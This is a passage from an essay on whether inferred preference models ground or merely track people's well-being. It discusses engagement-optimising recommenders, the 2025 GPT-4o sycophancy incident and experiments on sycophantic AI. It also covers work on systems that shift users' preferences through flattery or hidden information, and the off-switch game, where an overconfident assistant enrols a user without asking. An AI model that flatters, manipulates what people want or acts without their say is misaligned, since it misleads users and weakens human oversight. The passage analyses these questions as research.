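The concession is also of little use to the owners of any actual model, because the best interpretation has to make sense of everything Ruth says, does and believes, and a log of her evenings contains very little of this. There may also be no single best interpretation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the thesis of indeterminacy implies that there is never a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

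Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out the idea that Omar longs to stand in cold rain. The principle of charity would rule it out, but might not settle whether Ruth prefers the series or the piano. If two equally good interpretations differ on this, interpretivism implies that there is no fact about which she prefers, and a subjectivist would have to say that there is also no fact about which is better for her. A company might choose one of the interpretations, as a judge settles a point that the law leaves open, but nothing about Ruth gives the company the authority that a legal system gives a judge.

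Interpretivism is controversial for other reasons. Weather watchers would have desires but no behaviour to interpret. A hollow body that Martians steered by radio could behave exactly like a person, though few people would say that the body wanted anything. Subjectivists who ground well-being in attraction or pleasure have particular reason to doubt interpretivism, since they think it matters whether there is a subject who finds things appealing.

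### When asking a question creates the preference

Sometimes people have no preference until someone asks for one. Psychologists including Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein have argued that people often construct preferences when they need them. In Slovic and Lichtenstein's best-known experiments, people compared a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a larger prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this research along with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people like a medical treatment better when doctors tell them how many patients survive than when doctors tell them how many die. They conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

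Imagine that Ruth's assistant asks whether she would like to spend a week by a lake or in the mountains. She has never thought about it, but the assistant includes a photograph of the lake, so she picks the lake. Over the next month she looks forward to it more and more. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that choosing something can make people value it more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If the photograph had shown the mountains, Ruth might have come to look forward to them instead.

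A subjectivist can say that the question only caused her eagerness, and that her eagerness is what makes the week by the lake good for her. If the software lost her answer the next day, she would still look forward to the lake.

The case is harder to describe if she names the lake and then forgets about it. Her preference may be nothing more than the answer she gave, which she could not have given without a question. Similarly, saying "I do" marries people only as part of a ceremony. The question therefore seems to be part of her preference for the lake, and not merely a cause of it.

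But such a preference probably doesn't ground any part of Ruth's good. If the lake does not appeal to her and she takes no pleasure in it, theories based on attraction or pleasure imply that going there is not good for her in itself, whatever she told the assistant. On a theory that counts behavioural desires, going could still be good for her in itself, but probably only if she wants the lake when she gets there.

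In both cases, asking the question creates the preference. The software fits a model to the answer afterwards, so that model does not create the preference. An earlier model may have selected the photograph, which would make it one of the causes of Ruth's preference. If that earlier model had predicted that she would choose the lake, it would have predicted the effect of the photograph it selected, because she had no preference to track before she was asked.

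### A person who wants whatever the model recommends

The argument faces a serious problem when someone wants to follow a model. Ines has used an assistant for years and has come to want, for its own sake, to do whatever it recommends. It recommends a walk, and she goes for one and is delighted to have followed the recommendation. If it had recommended a museum, going to the museum would have been good for her in the same way, and the walk would not. If the company had deleted the model, neither would have been good for her in that way. Unlike Ruth's model, Ines's model affects what is good for her even when her underlying attitude stays the same.

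So a preference model can sometimes help to ground what is good for a person. The model's recommendation helps to make the walk good for Ines because it makes the walk an instance of what she wants. Its role is like that of the jokes in Ruth's phone call or the building's height. The recommendation matters only because Ines wants to follow the model, just as the height matters only because of the law.

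Almost anything could play this role. If Ines wanted to do whatever her horoscope advised, the horoscope would help to make the walk good for her, and a coin would do the same for someone who wanted to obey it. The assistant's model could play the role even if it were inaccurate, or if the company had trained it on a stranger's data instead of hers. The argument still holds if we conclude instead that a preference model does not ground a person's good by representing that person's attitudes.

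Unlike Ines, most people follow recommendations because they expect to enjoy the result. If such a person hates the walk, the model's recommendation does not make up for that, and they have just relied on a poor guide.

Someone might instead want to do whatever a *correct* model of her preferences would recommend. This wish alone doesn't determine what the model would recommend. A correct model would have to include her other preferences, and if she had none, every recommendation would be equally correct.

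Ines's case also shows how a model can predict perfectly without tracking an independent preference between activities. Nothing about her favours either the walk or the museum until the assistant recommends one. Suppose the assistant updates its ranking to match what she does. She does whichever activity it ranks first, so her behaviour will confirm any ranking it starts with.

### If subjectivism is false

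If objectivists are right, Ruth's attitudes do not make friendship good for her, so a model could not make it good for her by grounding or representing those attitudes. At most, the model tracks her response to what is good for her.

This picture fits well with a theory that Stampe and Graham Oddie each proposed, that to desire something is for it to appear good. If so, a desire resembles a perception, which can be accurate or inaccurate. For an objectivist who accepts this theory, Ruth's desires are themselves like thermometer readings, and a preference model estimates those desires from her behaviour.

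Each step adds room for error. Suppose that the evening Ruth desires more is the better one for her 90% of the time, that a model correctly identifies which evening she desires more 80% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The model then picks the better of two evenings when her desire and the model's guess are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If her desires were no better than chance, the model would be right only half the time, however accurately it identified them. If instead her desires ground what is good for her, the first kind of error disappears, and the model is right 80% of the time.

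An objectivist could have reason to make the model less faithful to Ruth's preferences. If friendship is good for her and she cares too little about it, giving extra weight to calls with her sister could make the model a better guide to her good. A subjectivist would consider this change an error unless it brought the ranking closer to Ruth's own attitudes. So two engineers who agree about everything Ruth does and feels may still disagree about which model is better, because they disagree about what it should track.

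On hybrid theories, a person's attitudes ground part of what is good for them, and a model of those attitudes can track that part. The theorist would need other evidence to assess the rest, such as whether the friendships Ruth enjoys are real.

### Whether tracking is enough

In practice, it largely doesn't matter whether a preference model grounds a person's good or only tracks it. A thermometer helps doctors treat fevers even though its reading isn't what makes a patient feverish, and a preference model could be just as useful without making anything good. An assistant that always suggested what was best for Ruth would serve her well in either case.

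The distinction between grounding and tracking matters when the model and the person disagree. Suppose the model ranks a television series first for Ruth, but she says it bores her. If the model only tracks what is good for her, her complaint is evidence that the model is wrong, and the engineer should consider correcting it. If the model grounded what is good for her, it could not be wrong, and Ruth would be mistaken to think the series was a bad choice for her.

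Tracking is enough for practical purposes only if, among other conditions, it is reliable. The model's ranking has to match what is better and worse for Ruth most of the time, especially where a mistake would do serious harm. If someone uses the model to decide whether a small pleasure is worth a large risk, it also has to be roughly right about how much better or worse each option is. All three accounts of what Omar wanted predicted his evenings equally well, so predicting behaviour well is not enough to show that a model is reliable. An engineer has to check it against evidence other than the choices it was built to fit, such as what people say on different days, whether they seem to enjoy what they chose, and whether they miss it when it is gone.

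A preference model also has to stay reliable in new situations. A mercury thermometer may be accurate all year in London but will be useless in the coldest parts of Siberia, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. A model fitted to Ruth's evenings at home may similarly fail if her sister moves in next door. To be useful after the move, it has to represent what Ruth likes about her evenings, not just which ones she has tended to choose. Skalse and colleagues showed that behaviour in the old circumstances may not contain that information.

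Finally, the model has to stay reliable when someone acts on it. Once Ruth's assistant starts the series at eight without being asked, she will often leave it on. The log will record this as her choice, so the series can rise in the ranking even though she likes it no more than before. Using the model also changes which of its errors matter. Overestimating how much Ruth likes a quiz show does no harm while nobody consults the ranking, but software that picks whatever ranks highest will pick the show because of that error. An engineer who checks the ranking only against what she watches next may not notice, because starting an episode automatically makes her more likely to watch what the ranking favours.

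## How inferred preferences and well-being come apart when a system optimises for them

Suppose a model scores each of a streaming service's 1,000 programmes for how good an evening with it would be for Ruth. The scores for 990 of them are correct and lie between 0 and 10. The other ten programmes end every episode on a cliffhanger. Ruth nearly always watches the next episode, so the model gives them 12, but she gets so little out of them that they should score 1. If the model is used to compare two programmes chosen at random, there is a 98% chance that neither is one of the ten and that it ranks them correctly. But software that picks the highest-scoring programme in the whole catalogue will always choose one of the ten, so Ruth gets an evening worth 1 when she could have had one worth nearly 10.

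The model is equally accurate in both uses, but the search finds the programmes that the model overestimates, as it did with the quiz show. Even rare errors can therefore determine which programme is chosen, as long as they are larger than the differences between the good options.

### Three causes

The model may have learned only Ruth's behavioural desires. It correctly predicts that she will start the next episode, but nothing in it represents whether the episode appeals to her. More records of the same kind would improve its predictions, but it still wouldn't represent what appeals to her.

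Or the company may try to estimate what appeals to her and misjudge which of her choices are mistakes. If its planner doesn't account for tiredness or impulse, the model treats every slip as a preference. A planner can also make the opposite mistake, treating something she loves as a slip because she does it late at night.

The system may also change Ruth's preferences. The model might correctly infer in January that she prefers the piano to the series, and in June that she prefers the series, after five months of automatically played episodes have given her a taste for it. Better measurement would not help, because both inferences are correct.

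A log of someone scrolling until two in the morning is compatible with any of the three causes. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence or a model with explicit assumptions about errors.

### A user who stays longer and gains less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built such a model for online platforms. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

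In their model, a user sees a stream of items, such as videos. An impulsive part of the mind, "system 1", carries on to the next item automatically with probability p. Otherwise a forward-looking part, "system 2", decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to it on average, and afterwards the items are worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. The expected number of items the user watches, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are then:

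E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

1/(1 − q) is the number of items the user watches before they have had enough, and p/(1 − p) is the number they then watch on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and stays away.

If W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, Ruth wants five videos on average, and each of those videos benefits her by 1.

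| Chance that she carries on automatically (p) | Videos she watches | Videos she watches after having had enough | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who can vary only p, and who takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, will raise p to 5/6. This doubles Ruth's viewing and removes all of its benefit to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any starting values at which the platform is worth visiting. If the engineer raises p slightly above 5/6, Ruth abruptly quits.

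The engineer cannot detect the harm from session length, because Ruth would also watch ten videos if they held her interest for longer, so that q was 0.9 and p was 0, but her net benefit would then be 10. In the model, the company only wants to benefit its users, so the harm comes from the inference and not from a conflict between users and advertisers.

Content that is hard to stop watching can still be good for people. Suppose more gripping videos are also better, so that v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. Ruth then benefits most when p is about 0.55, where she watches about six videos and gains about 6.5. Her sessions keep getting longer as p rises further, and when p is about 0.9 she watches more than 14 videos and her net benefit is back to zero.

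Kleinberg and colleagues measure benefit by the preferences of system 2, which they treat as the person's actual preferences. The values-based theory could accept this measure, as could a theory that idealises a person's desires. A hedonist or an attraction theorist would ask whether Ruth enjoyed the five extra videos. The model assigns those videos no value by assumption, so it shows what follows if they are worthless to her, but not how often such videos are worthless.

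### What people use and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared people's use of Twitter with their own reports of what they wanted to see. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

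Readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

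The question about whether readers want similar tweets measures stated preferences. A theory based on considered preferences could accept the answers as evidence of well-being, though someone may want to see something without being better off for it. A hedonist would look at the reported feelings, which are mixed. Across all tweets, the algorithm's choices made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. An objectivist who counts knowledge as a good might think that an accurate report benefits a reader even if it enrages them.

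In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) compared people's use of social media with limits they set for themselves. The sample was roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to Brookings' summary, *Digital addiction*. In 2020 the economists offered temporary payments for using social media less, and also let people limit their future screen time. The payments reduced use even after they ended, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. The optional limits also reduced use substantially. Using a model of habit and self-control, the economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

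When people choose less screen time in advance but more in the moment, both sides of the conflict are choices. Bernheim and Rangel's approach ranks neither option above the other unless someone first excludes one of the choices. The 31% estimate depends on giving priority to what people want in advance. A values-based theorist might defend this, because people who plan a limit are usually acting on what they care about. An attraction theorist would want to know whether the extra hour appealed to them at the time.

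Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. This matters for the party guest because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user avoids any platform that would make her worse off. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay may visit such a platform anyway. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* gives some evidence about the effects of using less. Participants said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate. Hedonists could take better sleep as a sign of pleasanter days, and an objectivist who counts health among the goods could count it directly. For a subjectivist, it is a benefit only if the participants wanted it or enjoyed what it made possible.

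### The case for relying on choices

A company could reply that people's statements are no better evidence than their behaviour. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have tired of answering the same questions about some twenty tweets. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by people's stated preferences, the feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers may therefore be biased too.

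Choices also require people to give something up, which survey answers usually do not. Someone who gives up a free evening to watch a documentary provides better evidence of their preferences than someone who tells a researcher they would like to see more documentaries. Twitter let people switch to the chronological feed, so a defender of choice data could add that anyone who really disliked the algorithm's selection was free to leave it.

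This is a good argument for taking seriously the choices that require sacrifice, but a sacrifice shows how strongly something moves a person, not whether it appeals to them. An addict may give up a great deal for a drug he takes no pleasure in. Many of the choices that platforms record also require almost no sacrifice at the time. One of the signals in Twitter's algorithm was whether a user would linger on a tweet for two minutes, which people can do without deciding to. The argument is a better reason to take seriously the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, since people who set one gave up something they expected to want later.

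### Models that people approve of

Developers train language models on judgments that record people's approval. People give up nothing by approving, and they tend to approve of agreement. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively "sycophancy".

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some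 testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials rated it well.

This is the company's own diagnosis, and it did not measure anyone's well-being. The ratings recorded whether people liked a reply when they read it. A desire theorist could count getting a reply they liked as a small benefit to those people. But the ratings could not show whether someone benefited from quitting a job on the model's advice, because that depends on what happened afterwards.

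*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sycophantic AI in experiments. It first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 web forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model answered that his actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

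In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming system felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

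None of these results directly measures the user's well-being. An objectivist who counts friendship or virtue as good for everybody can treat the lower willingness to apologise as a sign of harm. A subjectivist would need to know whether the users cared about the relationship or about being fair, and would count the high ratings as some evidence against harm. An idealising subjectivist could discount the ratings because they rested partly on a mistake about what the system was doing. Participants often described the affirming system as "objective" or "fair" when it was merely agreeing with them.

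The experiment's comparison with a disapproving system is a weakness, because the gap between the groups could arise from affirmation making people surer of themselves or from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Meng (2026) questioned their methods in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single group of human advisers is an ideal standard, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. An editor, for instance, should agree less often than a friend.

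Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral system for comparison, and some of the expected harms did not appear. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic system did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral system. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so this result does not refute theirs, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters. Three weeks of sycophantic conversations also did not lead people to rate themselves more highly against the average person, although an earlier experiment described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had found such an effect.

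The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI system every other day. Participants who used the sycophantic system felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with them. Statistical analysis suggested that their satisfaction fell because the AI system made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

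The trial therefore supports different conclusions on different theories of well-being. A hedonist would weigh the improvement in mood after each conversation against any loss of pleasure in company. A subjectivist who thinks things are good for people because they like them would take the lower satisfaction as evidence that people were getting less from their friends. The difference in satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory.

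In another of their experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. By a choice-based standard, it would be the best of the three for those people. They had tried the alternatives, but they had not experienced the effects of using it for three weeks. Some users also defend sycophantic replies on reflection. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT, found serious worries about sycophancy in about 9% of the discussions, but also found people who credited ChatGPT's validation with improving their mental health. If they are right, then on most theories of well-being it benefited them.

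### When a system changes what people want

Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic system also became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. A system trained to get approval could in principle bring about such changes because they lead to more approval later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility by replacing the usual fixed reward function with a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in, and letting the system's actions move the person from one state to another.

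In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first hates the idea and gives each showing a reward of −100. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing a reward of +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state of mind. Counting a day without conspiracy theories as 0, three days of them come out as follows:

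| Whose evaluation counts | Three days of conspiracy theories | Three days without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's daily evaluations will convert him if it plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement over time implicitly have this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. They liken standard training on human judgments to using Bob's final evaluation, because people judge a reply after reading it. Such training can reward a model for winning people over through flattery or hiding information.

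Using Bob's first evaluation would protect him here, but would also mean keeping him a conspiracy theorist if he had been one on the first day. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The numbers would fit a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. So the reward functions alone do not determine which changes are improvements.

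The example is invented, and there is limited evidence that real systems change attitudes this much. Allcott and colleagues found that using social media is habit-forming, but Milli and colleagues cite several studies that failed to find long-term changes in users' beliefs due to ranking algorithms.

### Why this is a problem for subjectivists

An objectivist who thinks that knowledge is good for everyone can say that Bob is worse off as a conspiracy theorist, however much he enjoys it, but this is harder for a subjectivist to say. On Heathwood's simple desire theory, a desire that someone else produced counts like any other, provided the person still has it when it is fulfilled. If conspiracy theories really appeal to Bob on the second day, then seeing them is good for him in itself, and enough such days could outweigh what he lost on the first.

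The system causes Bob's attitudes, but the attitudes themselves still ground what is good for him. However, a company that can produce attitudes could produce ones that are easy to satisfy, and a model that tracked them perfectly would rate Bob's life as going well. A subjectivist can say that a model is wrong about Bob when it has learned only behavioural desires or has misjudged errors, but this model might be right about him.

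A subjectivist can first point to Bob's other desires. He presumably wants to know what is really going on, and if the theories are false, that desire is frustrated without his noticing. He may also lose friends he still cares about. His life could then be worse overall by his own standards. This reply would not apply to Ruth if the assistant gave her a taste for crime drama, since liking a series involves no false belief. But it is less clear that anything bad has happened to her, unless she has lost something she wanted more.

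The numbers in the example also need justification, because behaviour may not determine the scale or the zero point of anyone's rewards. So it may not show how Bob's rewards on Monday compare in size with those on Tuesday, or whether either day was good for him. A subjectivist can therefore accept that Bob's new attitudes count and still deny that the system's total of 100 measures how much he has gained.

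Idealisation helps when a new attitude depends on ignorance. People who valued an AI system's praise because they thought the system was impartial might stop valuing it if they learned that the system praised nearly everyone. But others may know this and still find the praise comforting. A subjectivist who required only good information would have to count the praise as a benefit to them.

Another option is to discount attitudes that a system produced in ways the person would have objected to beforehand. Bob would have objected, so his enthusiasm would not count. The advantage is that this relies on Bob's own earlier attitudes instead of an outside standard. But the child who hated her first piano lesson objected too, so any enjoyment she later took in playing would not count either. A subjectivist would also have to explain why Bob's attitude on Monday determines what is good for him a year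 later, when he no longer has it.

A subjectivist could instead accept that the new attitudes count and condemn the influence on moral grounds. Heathwood is an objectivist about morality, so he could say that the company wronged Bob by changing him without his consent, whether or not Bob gained from it. This objection would hold even if every later measurement of Bob's well-being were correct.

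## What an AI system should aim at if inferred preferences are evidence

A company that wanted to treat Bob and Ruth well would still have to decide what its system should aim at. If inferred preferences are only evidence, the company has to say what it hopes to learn from someone's behaviour, because fitting that behaviour well is not an end in itself.

### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could aim at. To see how they differ, suppose Ruth tells her assistant to play the crime series until she says stop, and then falls asleep.

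| Target | What the assistant might do | Would a subjectivist accept this target as what is good for Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Play episodes all night, because she never said stop | No, though her request is evidence of what she wants |
| Expressed intentions | Stop when she falls asleep, as she obviously meant it to | No, since people also intend things out of duty or for other people's sake |
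| Revealed preferences | Start the series again tomorrow, because her log favours it | Only if behavioural desires are the attitudes that count |
| Informed preferences | Wake her in time to ring her sister, if she would want that when rational and informed | Yes, if idealised attitudes are the ones that count |
| Interests | Do whatever is best for her | Yes, if her attitudes determine what is best for her |
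| Values | Turn the sound down, because it would be wrong to keep the neighbours awake | No, since this target concerns what the assistant morally ought to do |

Gabriel describes the fifth target as what is best for a person "objectively speaking". This could mean that what is best doesn't depend on the person's beliefs, or that it doesn't depend on any of their attitudes. A subjectivist can accept the first reading, since Ruth can be wrong about what she would find appealing. Gabriel's examples, which include health, education, autonomy and social relationships, suggest something closer to an objective list.

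He sees some advantages in revealed preferences. Economists have studied them thoroughly, and a system can use them to react quickly when nobody is giving it instructions. But they provide little information about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. He also raises three other objections. People prefer some things that harm them, for example because of addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may have adapted by wanting less.

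Only the objections about harm and adaptation concern the person's own good. If Ruth spitefully wanted the couple upstairs to split up, and they did, a desire theorist might have to say that she benefited. The reason for an assistant not to help her split them up is the harm to the couple. On the desire theory, removing spiteful preferences from a model of Ruth would make the assistant behave better but make the model a less accurate guide to what is good for her.

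Informed preferences would avoid many of these mistakes. But Gabriel notes that, on Hume's view, a fully informed person could still want almost anything, including harm to themselves.

### Preferences as hidden facts

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally defines an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. The robot does not acquire the person's desires. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

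One of the paper's examples shows how far a choice can differ from the preference behind it. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items first, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw her make two paperclips might infer only that θ was above 0.5. If it thought all values above 0.5 equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

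She therefore does best to make one of each, although she would rather have two paperclips. An economist could correctly say that she chose the better outcome overall. But to help her, the robot has to work out how much she values paperclips, and she chose her action partly to communicate that.

Like the game, Russell's principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences treats preferences as hidden facts and behaviour as evidence of them, so neither needs a grounding claim. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this set-up, in which only the human observes the parameter that represents the objective.

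Someone could strengthen the principle to say that a preference doesn't exist if it would never affect any actual or possible choice. The weather watchers count against that version, but assistance games don't depend on it. They require only that the preferences of the people a robot is helping affect what those people do.

The game does assume that Ruth knows what she wants and that θ stays the same. Either assumption may be false, since she may be unsure whether she misses the piano, and her assistant may change her tastes. The game also doesn't specify which attitudes θ represents. If θ includes her concern for famine victims, maximising the reward will sometimes make her worse off, which is what she would want.

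### Why an uncertain machine would defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose Ruth's assistant could enroll her in a choir, and it assigns a 60% chance to this being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Enrolling her without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and Ruth says yes if the choir would be good for her and no if it would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, asking first is never worse than acting without asking or doing nothing, and it is strictly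 better when the assistant is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

The proof requires the person's response to depend on what the action is worth to her. If Ruth answered at random, waiting would have no advantage. Waiting would also have no advantage if the assistant's estimate determined how good the choir was for her. The choir would then be worth 2 because the assistant had estimated 2, and Ruth's refusal could not show that the estimate was wrong. So the argument for deference works only if the preference model estimates something it does not determine.

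People also make mistakes. Let p be the assistant's probability that the choir is good for Ruth, and let e be the probability that she answers wrongly, whichever answer is right. The value of asking her is 10(p − e), and the value of enrolling her without asking is 10(2p − 1). If p is at least one half, asking is better whenever e is less than 1 − p, so the assistant defers if it thinks Ruth is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60% sure, it will ask her even if she is wrong 30% of the time. If it is 95% sure, it will enrol her without asking even if she is wrong only 10% of the time.

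Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people seldom make mistakes when a lot is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a person who communicates preferences imperfectly. The robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off-switch working, but uncertainty may not be enough.

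Both p and e are the assistant's estimates, and a misspecified planner can distort either. Suppose the assistant believes that tired people give the wrong answer to invitations 45% of the time. It will value asking Ruth at 1.5 and enrol her without asking. If she in fact answers wrongly only 5% of the time, asking would have been worth 5.5. The planner can also make the assistant too confident. If the planner treats every evening of television as a considered choice, a few hundred evenings may leave the assistant almost certain that Ruth prefers television, and it will then discount her when she says she doesn't.

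An engineer can make the assistant uncertain about the planner as well. This helps, but as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the assistant still cannot tell from Ruth's behaviour alone which planner is right. Another reason to ask her is that, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a person may know something about the situation that the robot doesn't. Ruth may know, for instance, that the choir is about to disband. This reason would apply even if the assistant were certain of her preferences.

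### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for a system that serves only one person. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a ranking of options leaves out much of what matters to them. Preferences are also often incomplete, depend on context and other people, and change. If Ruth preferred the piano in January and prefers the series in June, she has no single preference for the whole year that an assistant could follow. The assistant could follow the June preference if she had learned something in between, but if her tastes have merely drifted, neither preference is better informed.

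They accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries is usually willing to trade quality against cost, and the software's mistakes will affect only the shopping. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead at the norms that make someone a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it already knows what a person wants. If two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is better. It may put someone's values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others.

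Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already work toward such norms, although they describe their methods as learning preferences. Developers usually ask raters which of two replies from a language model is more helpful or less harmful, not which would make the raters' own lives better. A rater might answer these two questions differently. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories. That is good evidence about what they would enjoy, but weaker evidence about what the model should be allowed to do, since the copyright holders have a claim too.

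A defender of preference learning can answer that this changes what the data are evidence of but gives no reason to stop collecting them. Developers would still learn the norms of assistance from people's judgments. An assistant also has to find out what Ruth's values are to respect them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it would need to learn each user's preferences. Applying a norm sensibly takes similar knowledge. An assistant that had learned never to interrupt the series would need to understand a good deal about Ruth to make an exception when her sister rang from a hospital. Existing norms may also suit human assistants better than software, because they developed for people who forget things and usually work for one employer, not for a system that remembers everything and advises millions.

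The defender could also use a richer notion of preference, which allows for incomparable options and includes people's wishes about how an assistant should treat them. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't solve the problem that preferences change. Even if Ruth had a view in January about how much her January preferences should count later, she might have changed her mind about that too by June.

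The two approaches therefore disagree mainly about what to do with the evidence, not about the evidence itself. The norms of assistance help determine how an assistant should treat Ruth, but most of them would be the same whether her good consisted in pleasure, desire or friendship.

### What alignment researchers assume

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how alignment researchers understand human values. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback or aligning language models. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

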